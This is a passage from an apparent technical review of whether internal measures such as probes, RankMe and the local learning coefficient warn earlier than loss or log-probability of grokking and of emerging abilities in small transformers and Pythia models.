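Only Wang and colleagues report false alarms alongside lead times, and in their results earlier warning came with more false alarms. With a threshold of five times the baseline in a single window, the alarm caught all five grokking runs with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but it also fired in 11 of the 12 other runs. At 20 times the baseline, it fired in only three of those 12 but caught just two of the five grokking runs. Training stopped at step 6,000, and some networks without weight decay generalize only after 500,000 steps, so some of the false alarms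 may be premature rather than wrong, though a warning that far ahead would be of little use.

Xu and Golwala also support their alarms with interventions. When Golwala cut weight decay to a tenth as the ILDR alarm fired, the mean grokking step rose from 5,567 to 16,267. Golwala takes this as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition for generalization, but did not test the same cut at other moments. In Lin and Wang's branches, even small changes in weight decay at many points on the plateau could shift when grokking happened. Xu pushed the weights in directions that raise the defect. This did not make networks grok sooner in modular arithmetic, but similar pushes roughly halved the time to grok on Dyck. Wang and colleagues controlled for timing by halving the learning rate when their alarm fired, at a fixed step, or at a random step. Halving it at the alarm did not reliably speed up grokking, and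 one of the ten runs then failed to grok.

### An early alarm from outputs alone

Wang and colleagues' alarm is a behavioral metric by the definitions used here. It doesn't need held-out examples, because the log-probabilities on training examples keep changing after the network gets all of them right. In some runs, those changes were enough to set off an alarm well before test accuracy reached 99%.

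The evidence for this alarm is thin, though. With five grokking runs, the 95% interval for the share it catches is 28% to over 99%, and the interval for the false-alarm rate is 21% to 79%. The median lead of 1,068 steps excludes alarms that came after the event. Including them reduces it to 574, with an interval from −226 to 2,426. The same rule never fired on another set of seeds, which had five grokking runs and 11 others. Wang and colleagues had not tuned the threshold on either set, and they say the second set does not support it.

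They also fed other measurements into the same procedure, using four runs that grokked:

| Input | Runs with an alarm | Alarms before the event |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer log-probability | 4 | 2 |
| Logits | 3 | 0 |
| Highest-scoring outputs | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden activations | 0 | 0 |

The two early alarms led by 142 and 1,062 steps. The method gave a warning from the outputs but not from the activations, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the setup. Their method is designed for one number per example, which it reduces to 19 quantiles. The hidden activations were entered as about 1,900 numbers, with the same settings for the linear fit. An internal measure designed for activations, such as ILDR or a probe, might have done much better. The experiment therefore shows only that this procedure could not extract an alarm from the activations, not that they contain less information.

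Total weight size separated grokking runs from the rest better than the residual did, but it failed as an alarm. When Wang and colleagues scored each run by the highest value a measure reached, weight size had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.41 for the residual. The grokking runs mostly had stronger weight decay, though, so weight size may mainly reflect that setting, which the person training the network already knows. With a threshold chosen for a 50% false-alarm rate on other runs, weight size never triggered an alarm, while the residual detected three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps.

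### What internal readings add to training curves

None of these papers measures how much an internal reading adds to a forecast that already uses the ordinary curves. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) do this for a different problem in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, which predicts how a training run will end from its first few epochs. They trained 23,788 image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each, using three architectures and two datasets. They varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalization (which rescales activations), and deliberately included many settings near the border between success and failure, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

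For every epoch, the study recorded training loss, training accuracy and two internal measures: how consistently the gradients pointed the same way from batch to batch, and how much the weights had grown. It then built two forecasts on the same runs, using the same type of model. One used only the loss and accuracy curves for the first five epochs, and the other also used the internal measures.

The internal measures improved predictions in all six combinations of architecture and dataset, but often only slightly. The $R^2$ for predicting final accuracy rose by 0.005 to 0.060, and the AUROC for predicting whether a run would fail or finish in the top half rose by 0.002 to 0.021. Every 95% interval excluded zero, though Naik and colleagues consider the smallest gains too small to matter in most practical settings.

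In the case with the largest gain, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the internal measures reduced the average error by 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. Adding the four training settings to the curves reduced it more, from about 7.5 points to 4.0, and recording the settings takes no extra work. Naik and colleagues argue that internal measures still help once the settings are known, but they cite a comparison in which neither forecast used the settings. Weight growth depends directly on the learning rate and weight decay, so some of the gain from internal measures could come from the information they carry about those two settings.

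The curves were also training curves, and a forecast that used held-out loss might leave less for internal measures to add. This is especially so in grokking, where training curves flatten long before the network generalizes. For the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, even the forecast that used every input missed 19 of 289 failures. Most of the missed runs looked reasonable for five epochs, then leveled off just short of a usable accuracy or collapsed.

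## Suites of algorithmic tasks: probes and geometric measures against loss and accuracy

An internal measure that gives early warning on one task may work only because of how that task is built. Two studies each follow eight or more small tasks. One looks inside the networks for intermediate steps of the algorithm and compares their emergence with the held-out loss. The other compares five general-purpose measures with accuracy, and its newest version also compares the most promising one with log-probability.

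### Features that form while the loss is flat

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small transformers on ten textbook problems. Five of these are adding binary numbers, multiplying them, taking a majority vote over four majority votes, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, and picking the largest set of non-overlapping activities from a schedule. The other five are graph problems, such as finding the shortest path or listing the vertices in the order a breadth-first search visits them.

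For each amount of training compute, they tried many model sizes and settings and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. On six of the ten tasks, this loss improved little as compute increased, then dropped steeply. Before the drop, it was roughly constant on addition, the majority task, activity selection and the largest-sum task, and fell gradually on multiplication and breadth-first search. They saw similar drops within single training runs.

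They then trained linear probes on the activations to read intermediate results, such as the carry in addition or the queue of vertices waiting to be explored in breadth-first search. They trained a separate probe for each layer and token position on 10,000 held-out examples, chose the best layer for each position, and tested that layer's probe on 1,000 more. As a baseline, they did the same with a copy of the network with random weights.

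On four tasks, the probes beat this baseline before the loss dropped. Naidu's team call the features the probes found "quiet" and those that appear during or after the drop "loud". The quiet features appeared first at early token positions in the addition, multiplication and largest-sum tasks, and at late positions in breadth-first search. Many quiet features faded at the highest compute budgets. Naidu's team suggest that the network may have switched to another representation, but they did not investigate this.

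This lead over held-out loss is stronger evidence than a lead over accuracy, because loss is a finer metric. Held-out loss is also a fairer baseline here than in modular addition, because each network trained on each example at most once and so had no memorized answers to make it confidently wrong on new examples.

However, the loss was not completely flat. Naidu and colleagues' description of the slow phase includes loss that is "decreasing slowly". This fits multiplication and breadth-first search better than their claim, in the version published in March 2026, that networks learn quiet features before any decrease in task loss.

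An average over all output positions can also hide early progress. In 16-bit addition, a network that had fully learned one of the 17 output bits and guessed the rest would lower its average loss by only about 6%, from 0.69 to 0.65. That drop would be easy to miss on a curve that later falls below 0.0001. Since the carry probes succeeded first at early positions, the obvious behavioral metric to try is the loss at each output position, which Naidu and colleagues don't report.

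They don't report a lead time in steps or a false-alarm rate either. Most of the probe curves compare separate runs, each trained to the end of its own compute budget. The runs just below the transition contain the quiet features but finish without learning the task, so an alarm triggered by those features would count as false, even though a longer run might have learned the task.

### What a probe for the carry can read

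A probe can also find information that the network does not use. *Before the Choice*, a 2026 paper on how language models represent upcoming choices, cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately read properties that the model did not need for its task. Barez and colleagues point out that an expressive enough probe can even succeed by exploiting noise.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one safeguard, a control task. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the real one, much of the real probe's accuracy may come from what the probe learned rather than from the network's representations. Naidu's probes are linear, which limits how much they can compute on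 their own, and the random-weight baseline shows how much information an untrained network passes along. But neither rules out that the network has learned to collect the right inputs without yet computing anything from them.

In the addition task, for example, the network writes the lowest bit first and can see the bits it has already written. The carry into a column then equals the majority of three bits from the column before: the two input bits and the opposite of the output bit. If the two input bits agree, they determine the carry. If they differ, the carry passes through unchanged, and the output bit is its opposite. A linear probe can compute a majority vote, so it can recover the carry perfectly as soon as the network's attention brings those three bits together, even if the network hasn't computed the carry itself.

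The quiet feature in the largest-sum task, whether the previous number in the list is negative, is simpler still. A probe can read it once the network attends to the previous token. The queue in breadth-first search and the carry in multiplication are harder to explain this way, but they come from the two tasks where the loss was already falling gradually, at least when Naidu and colleagues chose the best model at each budget. When they held model size fixed, as in the probing experiments, the slow and fast phases on graph tasks were more distinct.

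Even on this reading, the probes detect real progress, because the model must attend to the right tokens to solve the task. This reading also explains why the loss can stay flat on the addition task. Each output bit is the parity of the carry and two input bits, so knowing only some of those bits doesn't help predict it.

### Removing one direction

To test whether the networks need these features, Naidu and colleagues shifted the activations along the probe's direction until the probe's output was halfway between yes and no. They then compared the task loss with the loss after doing the same with random directions.

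| Task and feature | Loss, unchanged network | Loss, feature removed | Loss, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.031 | $7.8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 16-bit addition, input bit | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 32-bit addition, input bit | $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
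| Breadth-first search, queue | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |
| Largest sum, sign of previous number | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |

Removing the carry in 16-bit addition multiplied the loss by about 40 million, but only because the loss had been almost zero. The resulting loss was under 5% of the loss from guessing each bit, so the network still got most bits right.

The addition networks in these tests had already mastered the task, so the results show what a trained network depends on, not whether the carry had any effect during the plateau. The same test would reveal little about a network that is still guessing, because it has little skill to lose.

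Removing a single direction is also a weak test of whether a model needs the information it encodes. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran this kind of ablation on small sequence models, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy, because other directions carried the same information. On a task that involves tracking nested brackets, the model lost close to a third of its accuracy when the direction was deleted, even though the information could still be read from its activations.

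In the second row of the table, which comes from Naidu's own data, removing the direction for one input bit changed nothing, even though no network can add without information about the input bits. The loss can therefore stay the same even when the network needs the information, and a rise shows only that the network was relying on that direction.

Jiang's alternative is to remove directions one after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the drop in accuracy with that from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probed directions lowered accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random ones lowered it by less than 3%. The same test would probably confirm that Naidu's networks need the carry by the end of training, but it would not settle the question of timing. That would require intervening during the plateau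 and seeing whether the network then takes longer to learn.

### A plateau that is visible in the outputs

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, intervened during training and also measured an unusual behavioral metric. In their main task, a one-layer transformer receives 16 numbers and must output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. Their internal measure, the share of attention on the tokens needed for each answer, rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell.

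The outputs were changing too. Early in training, the network began repeating itself, and by about step 50 roughly 80% of its output tokens were the same as the next one. This repetition then decreased over the same 100 steps in which attention improved. Counting repeated tokens requires neither an answer key nor access to the network, whereas the attention measure requires knowing which tokens each answer depends on. Gopalani and Hu don't compare alarms based on the two measures, but their curves don't suggest that the attention measure would give much earlier warning.

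Interventions show that attention holds the network back. Multiplying the attention on the right tokens by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, and reducing that attention lengthened it. Giving the network its final attention weights at the start removed the plateau almost entirely, while giving it the final weights of its other components did not. Similar repetition appeared early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo. A fall in repetition may therefore be a general sign that a model is leaving its earliest stage of training, which would make it a poor warning of any particular ability.

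A network can also make progress that doesn't show in the loss, even with unlimited test data. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studies a network that learns to imitate a simpler one. Kumar proves that an idealized, infinitely wide version can find exactly the input directions that matter while its loss stays within 1% of the starting value, dropping only later. The proof assumes a small, fixed output layer, so at first the outputs are too small to reduce the error much.

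But the measure that reveals this progress is based on how the output changes when the input changes slightly. A tester could estimate it by nudging the inputs and recording the outputs, so it counts as a behavioral metric, like restricted loss.

### RankMe and four other internal measures

*Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) tests measures that, unlike probes, don't require the researcher to know which intermediate results to look for. Billa trained transformers on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication. Each task has three levels of difficulty. The first version of the paper covers five model sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million weights, with about 200 checkpoints for a typical run. At each checkpoint, Billa recorded accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answer on 1,000 examples of every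 task at every level.

The most promising measure is RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. Billa computed it on the last layer's activations for 200 examples of a task. Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of the table of activations, which measure how much the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i\Big), \qquad \bar\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

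If the activations extend equally along four directions and not at all along the others, RankMe is 4. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 training steps on every task and at every model size, then partly recovered. On modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 regardless of model size. Billa connects this to the circles that Nanda and colleagues found, since a circle fits in two dimensions.

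In the first version, Billa dated each ability to when accuracy rose above 10% and stayed there for five checkpoints. In the smallest model, RankMe changed before the ability appeared in 86% of cases. Two measures of how varied the gradients are changed first in about 62% and 50% of cases, and the largest curvatures of the loss in 17%. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which estimates the complexity of the network's current solution, changed first in none of 24 cases. On the four hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication), RankMe changed first in 75 to 100% of cases, depending on model size. RankMe was also the fastest to compute, at about one second per checkpoint, compared with 85 seconds for the better of the two gradient measures.

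Even so, Billa found that RankMe could not predict which ability would appear next. Its lowest early value correlated with the order in which the abilities appeared, but mostly because it separated the hard tasks from the easy ones, which the model learned within about 1,000 steps. Anyone could guess that split from the task descriptions. RankMe predicted the correct order for only 27% of pairs of easy tasks, compared with 50% expected by chance. For pairs of hard tasks, it was correct 78% of the time, largely because sorting was clearly the easiest and multiplication the hardest. For pairs whose order changed between model sizes, it was correct 26% of the time.

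### Rescoring RankMe against log-probability

Billa's newest version raises the accuracy threshold to 50% for three checkpoints in a row and counts only addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard. It dates the RankMe signal to the lowest point of the early collapse. It also repeats the comparison with log-probability, where the event is reaching a threshold set as a fraction of the total rise over training. Each entry in this table is the share of hard-task cases in which RankMe reached its minimum before that event.

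| Model size (weights) | 25% of the rise | 50% | 75% | 90% | Accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |

Billa argues that accuracy is the better way to date an ability, because accuracy is typically only 0 to 15% when log-probability is halfway up, and a model at that stage can't yet do the task. That is a reasonable way to define the event, but it doesn't show which alarm fires first. If the event is 50% accuracy, both RankMe and log-probability can be used as alarms for it. In every hard-task case at every model size, log-probability had made a quarter of its rise by the time RankMe reached its minimum (first column). RankMe therefore gave no earlier warning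 than that threshold, and at the larger sizes log-probability was usually even halfway up by the time RankMe reached its minimum.

This comparison favors log-probability in one respect, because its threshold is a quarter of the total rise, which nobody can know until the run is over. A live alarm would need a threshold set another way. RankMe's minimum has a similar problem, because one can recognize it only after the curve has turned upward. Part of the early rise in log-probability may also come from learning the format of the answers.

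RankMe's perfect record on hard tasks in most of the accuracy column is also less impressive than it looks, because the collapse happens at the start of training on every task, while the model needs thousands of steps to learn most of the hard ones. Billa searched for RankMe's minimum only within the first 10,000 steps, so the minimum is certain to come before any ability learned later. An alarm that always fired at step 200 would have done about as well. RankMe also came first in all 54 hard-task cases when Billa used three random seeds and six model sizes, but such an alarm could be expected to do the same.

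For the same reason, the false-alarm rate is likely to be very high. The collapse occurs on every task, so the alarm would have fired even on the hardest level of multiplication, where the smallest model never reached 50% accuracy. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, also found a rapid early collapse in OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. A developer can't use a change that occurs in every run to predict which abilities the model will learn.

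It is also unclear whether the collapse contributes to learning. Billa froze one of the smallest model's two layers during the first 1,000 steps. With one seed, freezing the output layer delayed learning of the hardest level of addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With a different seed, freezing either layer delayed it.

### The missing lead in Pythia

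In the first version, Billa also looked for the RankMe lead in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Billa wrote seven sets of test prompts, including subject–verb agreement, word analogies, arithmetic and factual recall. The early collapse appeared again, but RankMe changed after the behavior in the model with 160 million weights, and results were mixed in the one with 410 million. In the model with 2.8 billion weights, RankMe did not change distinctively around step 65,000, when arithmetic is known to improve abruptly.

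Billa attributes the failure to the training data. The small transformers were trained on the same kinds of problems that Billa used to compute RankMe, while Pythia was trained on general text, in which no ability has clear boundaries. The test sets for Pythia were also small, some with only 16 examples, which makes RankMe noisier.

But the event also changed, from accuracy above 10% on the small tasks to a sustained rise in log-probability above chance for Pythia. In the newest version, RankMe never came before the first quarter of the log-probability rise even on the small tasks, where the training data were the same, so changing the metric alone can remove the lead. The metric could therefore plausibly explain at least part of the Pythia result. The cause is still unclear because the training data, test sets and metric all changed together. Scoring Pythia on both accuracy and log-probability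 with the same prompts would help separate the effect of the metric from the other two.

The newest version also reports a success on Pythia-2.8B, where the RankMe signal came about 49,000 steps before the model learned logical deduction. If the signal was again the collapse near the start of training, the lead is long mainly because the model learned the task late.

### The LLC and stages of development

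Billa's result for the LLC appears to contradict earlier work. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC through the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They marked a boundary wherever the curve leveled off, which divided the run into five stages:

- Up to step 900, the model learned which token tends to follow which.
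- From 900 to 6,500, it learned common sequences of three or four tokens.
- From 6,500 to 8,500, some attention heads began to attend to the previous token.
- From 8,500 to 17,000, other heads completed the circuit for induction, and the model became better at using its context.
- In the last stage, they found no significant change.

Billa describes this as evidence that the LLC changes before behavior does, but Hoogland's team claim only that the stages roughly coincide with changes in structure and behavior. Billa's own finding is similar. The LLC moved at the same time as behavior in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other. The newest version of Billa's paper reports no distinct transition in the LLC, only an early peak followed by a steady decline. Neither study, then, provides evidence that the LLC gives early warning.

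Hoogland and colleagues do claim that the LLC can reveal developments that the loss doesn't show, without anyone having to work out the mechanism first. Their second network, which learned to predict numbers from examples in its input, supports this. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its LLC fell while it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. This deterioration shows up in the loss on large inputs but not in the average loss. A developer tracking the LLC could have seen that something was changing and that a narrower test was worth running.

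Used during training, though, the method would detect changes late. Hoogland's team found the boundaries by smoothing the finished LLC curve and looking for where its slope was close to zero. Someone watching the run would have to wait for more checkpoints to tell a plateau from a brief pause.

One signal in the language model did come early. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from a shared part of the activations. Hoogland and colleagues report that this happened before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. However, this signal is not the LLC, and they knew which heads to examine only because they had identified the finished circuit.

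Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the LLC separately for each attention head in the same kind of network. Heads that ended up doing similar jobs had similar LLC curves over training, so the curves could help a researcher sort heads by function without examining each one by hand. The team trusts the estimates to rank heads by complexity but can't guarantee that the values are accurate.

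## Language model pretraining: knowledge in the activations before it reaches the output

RankMe's lead on small tasks mostly disappeared on Pythia, but there is a stronger reason to expect early warning from probes in language models. A model learns its readout, the last layer, at the same time as its earlier layers. If the earlier layers come to represent a fact before the readout can use it, a probe could find the fact in the activations before the model's answers reflect it.

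For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the readout stores a row of numbers $w_v$. The logit for that token is the dot product $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final activation vector. When the model chooses between "are" and "is", the choice depends only on

$$m = h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}).$$

This margin is also the difference in log-probability between the two verbs, because the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit. Suppose $h$ shifts one way after a plural subject and the opposite way after a singular one. If the shift is at right angles to $w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, then $m$ stays the same, and whether the subject is plural has no effect on the model's preference between the two verbs. A probe can still detect whether the subject is plural, because it learns its own direction from labeled examples.

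### Subject and verb in Pythia

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for this lag in Pythia's public checkpoints in *Learning to Read Out*. Their simplest test uses 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are". At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to tell plural subjects from singular ones, tested it on nouns it had not seen, and counted how often the model itself preferred the right verb. They ran similar tests on other grammatical choices.

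| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.9B, agreement with varied nouns in between | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% | 97% |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1B, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |

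On simple agreement, the probe was close to perfect at step 512, while the model's choices were at chance. Those choices had improved by the next public checkpoint, at step 1,000, so the exact length of the lag is unknown. The two checkpoints are 0.3% of the full run apart. On the choice between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the output improved together.

The last row raises the problem of false alarms. The probe read the subject perfectly at step 512, but the model still chose the wrong verb a fifth of the time at the end of training. Similarly, on five of eight two-choice tasks in Pythia-6.9B, the probes ended at 99% accuracy or better, while the model's own choices stayed at least 9 points behind. On three of those five, which involve comparing numbers, a probe already scored 86 to 89% on the untrained network, probably because it could recognize the individual numbers. An alarm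 set at a fixed probe accuracy could therefore go off before training began.

### How much of the lag is due to the readout

To separate the two causes, He and colleagues decoded early activations with readouts from other checkpoints. At step 512, none of the intermediate readouts they tried beat chance on simple agreement in Pythia-6.9B. The poor performance therefore came partly from the activations, which had to change before any of those readouts could use the information the probe had found.

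A later readout did help in Pythia-1B at step 1,000, where the model's own readout preferred the right verb on 80.0% of prompts and the readout from the end of training did so on 92.5%. But rotating the final readout as a whole to match the early one as closely as possible reduced its score to 56.6%. The gain therefore came from the direction in which the final readout's rows point, and better relations among the rows alone would not have produced it. The gain also could not have served as a warning, because the final readout does not exist yet at step 1,000.

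On ordinary English text, Pythia-1B's readout at step 256 hardly lagged behind its activations. Replacing it with the best later readout lowered the loss by only 0.05, and using the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73. Across the full sample of Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50, but only 2.3% of the scored tokens were English, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training data.

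The most direct evidence that the readout can cause a lag comes from 31-million-weight models that He and colleagues trained themselves. They changed only the readout's learning rate and tracked how well a probe and the model's own output identified the frequency class of the next token. At a quarter of the normal rate, the output caught up with the probe by step 2,048, compared with step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate. The final losses were within 0.06 of each other. They ran each setting only once, but the result suggests a probe's lead depends partly on a training setting and could shrink if a developer sped up the readout.

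He and colleagues conclude that the lag matters mostly early in training. In Pythia, the readout reorganizes between about 0.4 and 1.1% of the way through training. After that, each checkpoint's activations work best with its own readout or that of a neighboring checkpoint. The mechanism is therefore less promising for abilities that appear late in training, although the lasting gaps on relative clauses show that activations can hold unused information for much longer.

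### Counting right verbs hides the margin

The output scores in the table are a form of accuracy. He and colleagues compute the margin $m$ for each prompt, but in their timelines they report only how often it favors the right verb. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as those with thresholded accuracy in earlier sections. The average margin in favor of the right verb at step 512 would settle the comparison.

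That average could be well above zero while the model scores exactly 50%. Suppose the model has a baseline preference of 1.0 for "is", a plural subject moves $m$ by 0.5 toward "are", and a singular one moves it by 0.5 toward "is". Then $m$ is −0.5 after plural subjects and −1.5 after singular ones, so the model always picks "is" and gets half the prompts right. But the margin in favor of the right verb averages 0.5, and the log-probabilities perfectly separate the two kinds of prompt.

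A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would always pick "is" on this test and score exactly 50%, because that noun, like "cabinet", is singular in every prompt. The average margin could have shown whether the subject had begun to influence the choice at all. With 320 independent prompts, an average margin of about a sixth of the prompt-to-prompt spread would be three standard errors from zero. Repeated nouns would make the real test less sensitive. The checkpoints are public and the prompts are short, so the experiment would take little compute.

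A tester can also get the probe's reading from the outputs alone. The final activation vector in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 numbers, which the readout turns into 50,432 logits. As long as the readout's rows cover all 4,096 dimensions, someone who knows the readout can work backward from the log-probabilities to the activations. Any linear probe on the final activations is then equivalent to a weighted sum of log-probabilities across the whole vocabulary. As with restricted loss, the signal is already in the outputs, but the tester has to find the right filter. This doesn't help if the tester sees only a few log-probabilities or heavily rounded ones, and it doesn't apply to probes on earlier layers.

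### Facts given in the prompt

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests whether the outputs hold as much information as the activations. The prompts list six names, each with a one-word task, followed by distracting text and a request for the task of one name. Guessing among the six tasks would be right 17% of the time.

In Pythia-1.4B, a probe's accuracy on this test rose from 26% at the first checkpoint to 97% at the last, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. But the model's output began to improve after only about 15% more training steps than the probe, with an interval from 21% fewer to 63% more. This is not clear evidence that the probe improved first, though the estimate may be too low because the probe already beat guessing at the first checkpoint.

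At the end of training, the probe also found the right task on 95% of the questions the model got wrong. The readout may still have had the information on those questions, because a model's logits can reveal the right answer even when the model picks the wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a model that always gives option A a logit of 0 and gives option B either −2 or −1, depending on which option is right. The model always picks A, but anyone who sees the logit for B can tell which option is right.

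They then trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the logits of the 25 possible tasks, and tested both on prompts with new wording. On 193 questions that the fully trained model had answered wrongly, the activation decoder was right 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%. Their log losses were almost equal. Both decoders were poor and had only 20 training examples per task, so a better decoder might still find an advantage in the activations. At step 1,000, both were close to guessing, so the comparison remains untested for early training.

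Simpler behavioral metrics also showed progress among the wrong answers, which accuracy does not measure. At step 1,000, the right task had the second-highest logit in 12 of 232 errors, about the rate expected by chance. By the end, it came second in 43 of 193. The median gap between the highest logit and the right task's logit fell from 2.9 to 1.6. The two sets of errors cover different questions, because the model had stopped making some of the early errors.

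The decoder comparison used only the final layer, so a probe on an earlier layer may still have a lead. In Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the best layer eventually beat one on the final layer by 32 percentage points.

### The same split in grokking

Activations improving before the readout can use them could also explain grokking. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked activations and readout separately in small networks learning modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations. To measure the quality of the activations, they projected them onto random directions and found the smallest number of directions that still let a linear classifier separate the answers. A smaller number means the activations are better organized.

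This number fell gradually throughout training. On test examples, 5 to 50% of its total fall came before grokking began, depending on the task and type of network. The updates to the readout favored the training examples. This bias was largest after the network had fitted its training data but before grokking began, and it was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok.

Chou and colleagues date the start of grokking from accuracy, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came before held-out log-probability moved. At the low end, 5% of the total fall would be hard to use as a warning. The account may also transfer poorly to pretraining, because a language model that sees most of its text only once has fewer memorized answers for the readout to favor.

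Chou and colleagues' method was more useful for diagnosis. In a published example of grokking on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test accuracy rises late and ends at about 80%, although an older method reaches nearly 98% on the full dataset. They found that the activations were getting worse before the rise and that the readout was overfitting. The original experiment had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, and the delay disappeared with ordinary settings.

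### Induction heads and the loss on repeated text

Supporters of behavioral metrics can answer that a change often looks hidden only because the tester averages over the wrong text. Induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence, are the standard example. According to Barez and colleagues, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. Only after the heads formed could a model that had read "A B C A B" use the first "A B C" to predict that C came next.

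The total loss showed only a small bump, as expected if few tokens depend on this skill. For instance, if only copying can predict 1% of tokens, and the loss on those tokens falls from 8 to 1, the total loss falls by just 0.07. On text made of repeated random sequences, almost every token in the second copy depends on copying, so the same change would be obvious.

Induction heads formed during the same window as the jump in the in-context learning score, so in these results they gave no clear warning of the change in behavior. Olsson and colleagues did show that the heads help cause the jump. They altered the attention calculation so that one layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then showed the jump, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models showed it earlier.

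A finer internal measure may still change before the behavioral metric does. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), many heads gradually came to behave like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. Howe's alarm, which tracks an earlier building block, also came before log-probability crossed a threshold. Induction therefore supports both sides, because a change that is barely visible in the total loss is clear in the loss on the right text, and a measure of the right component can still move before that.

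Barez and colleagues describe two other cases in which internal structure formed before an ability appeared. Chen and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn by filling in missing words. Attention heads began to follow grammatical relations before accuracy on a grammar test improved, but they did so during a sharp drop in the loss, so they may have given no earlier warning than the loss itself. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues (2025), the components that recall facts formed during a plateau in learning those facts, and performance then improved rapidly. This is a better candidate for an internal warning that precedes fine-grained behavioral metrics, provided that the log-probabilities of the facts were also flat during the plateau.

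### Knowing which examples to watch

Testing on repeated text would only occur to someone who already knows about induction, but most probes also require this kind of prior knowledge. To train a probe for subject number, a researcher has to decide that subject number matters and write labeled prompts. The same prompts can also be used to measure the log-probabilities of the verbs.

Recording the loss on every example and looking for groups that change together reduces the need to choose a subset in advance. Kangaslahti and colleagues did this with addition, but the loss curves alone missed the skill of carrying, so some of that need remains. Hu and colleagues (2023) took a more general approach, fitting a statistical model to many training metrics at once to divide a run into phases.

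Both methods work on records of a run, and using them as live alarms would again raise the problem of false alarms. A developer could track the loss on a thousand fixed subsets, chosen by topic, language, position in the text or amount of repetition. If each subset had a 1% chance of a false alarm during a run, about ten would produce one. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but delay the real warnings. The same trade-off applies to internal measures that scan thousands of components.

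### Tracking generalization and predicting test scores

Some internal measures are useful even if they give no early warning. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Li and colleagues used patterns in these choices to track generalization without a test set. A measure that follows generalization closely gives little advance warning of it, as with the LLC in modular addition, but it could help when test questions are scarce or have leaked into the training data.

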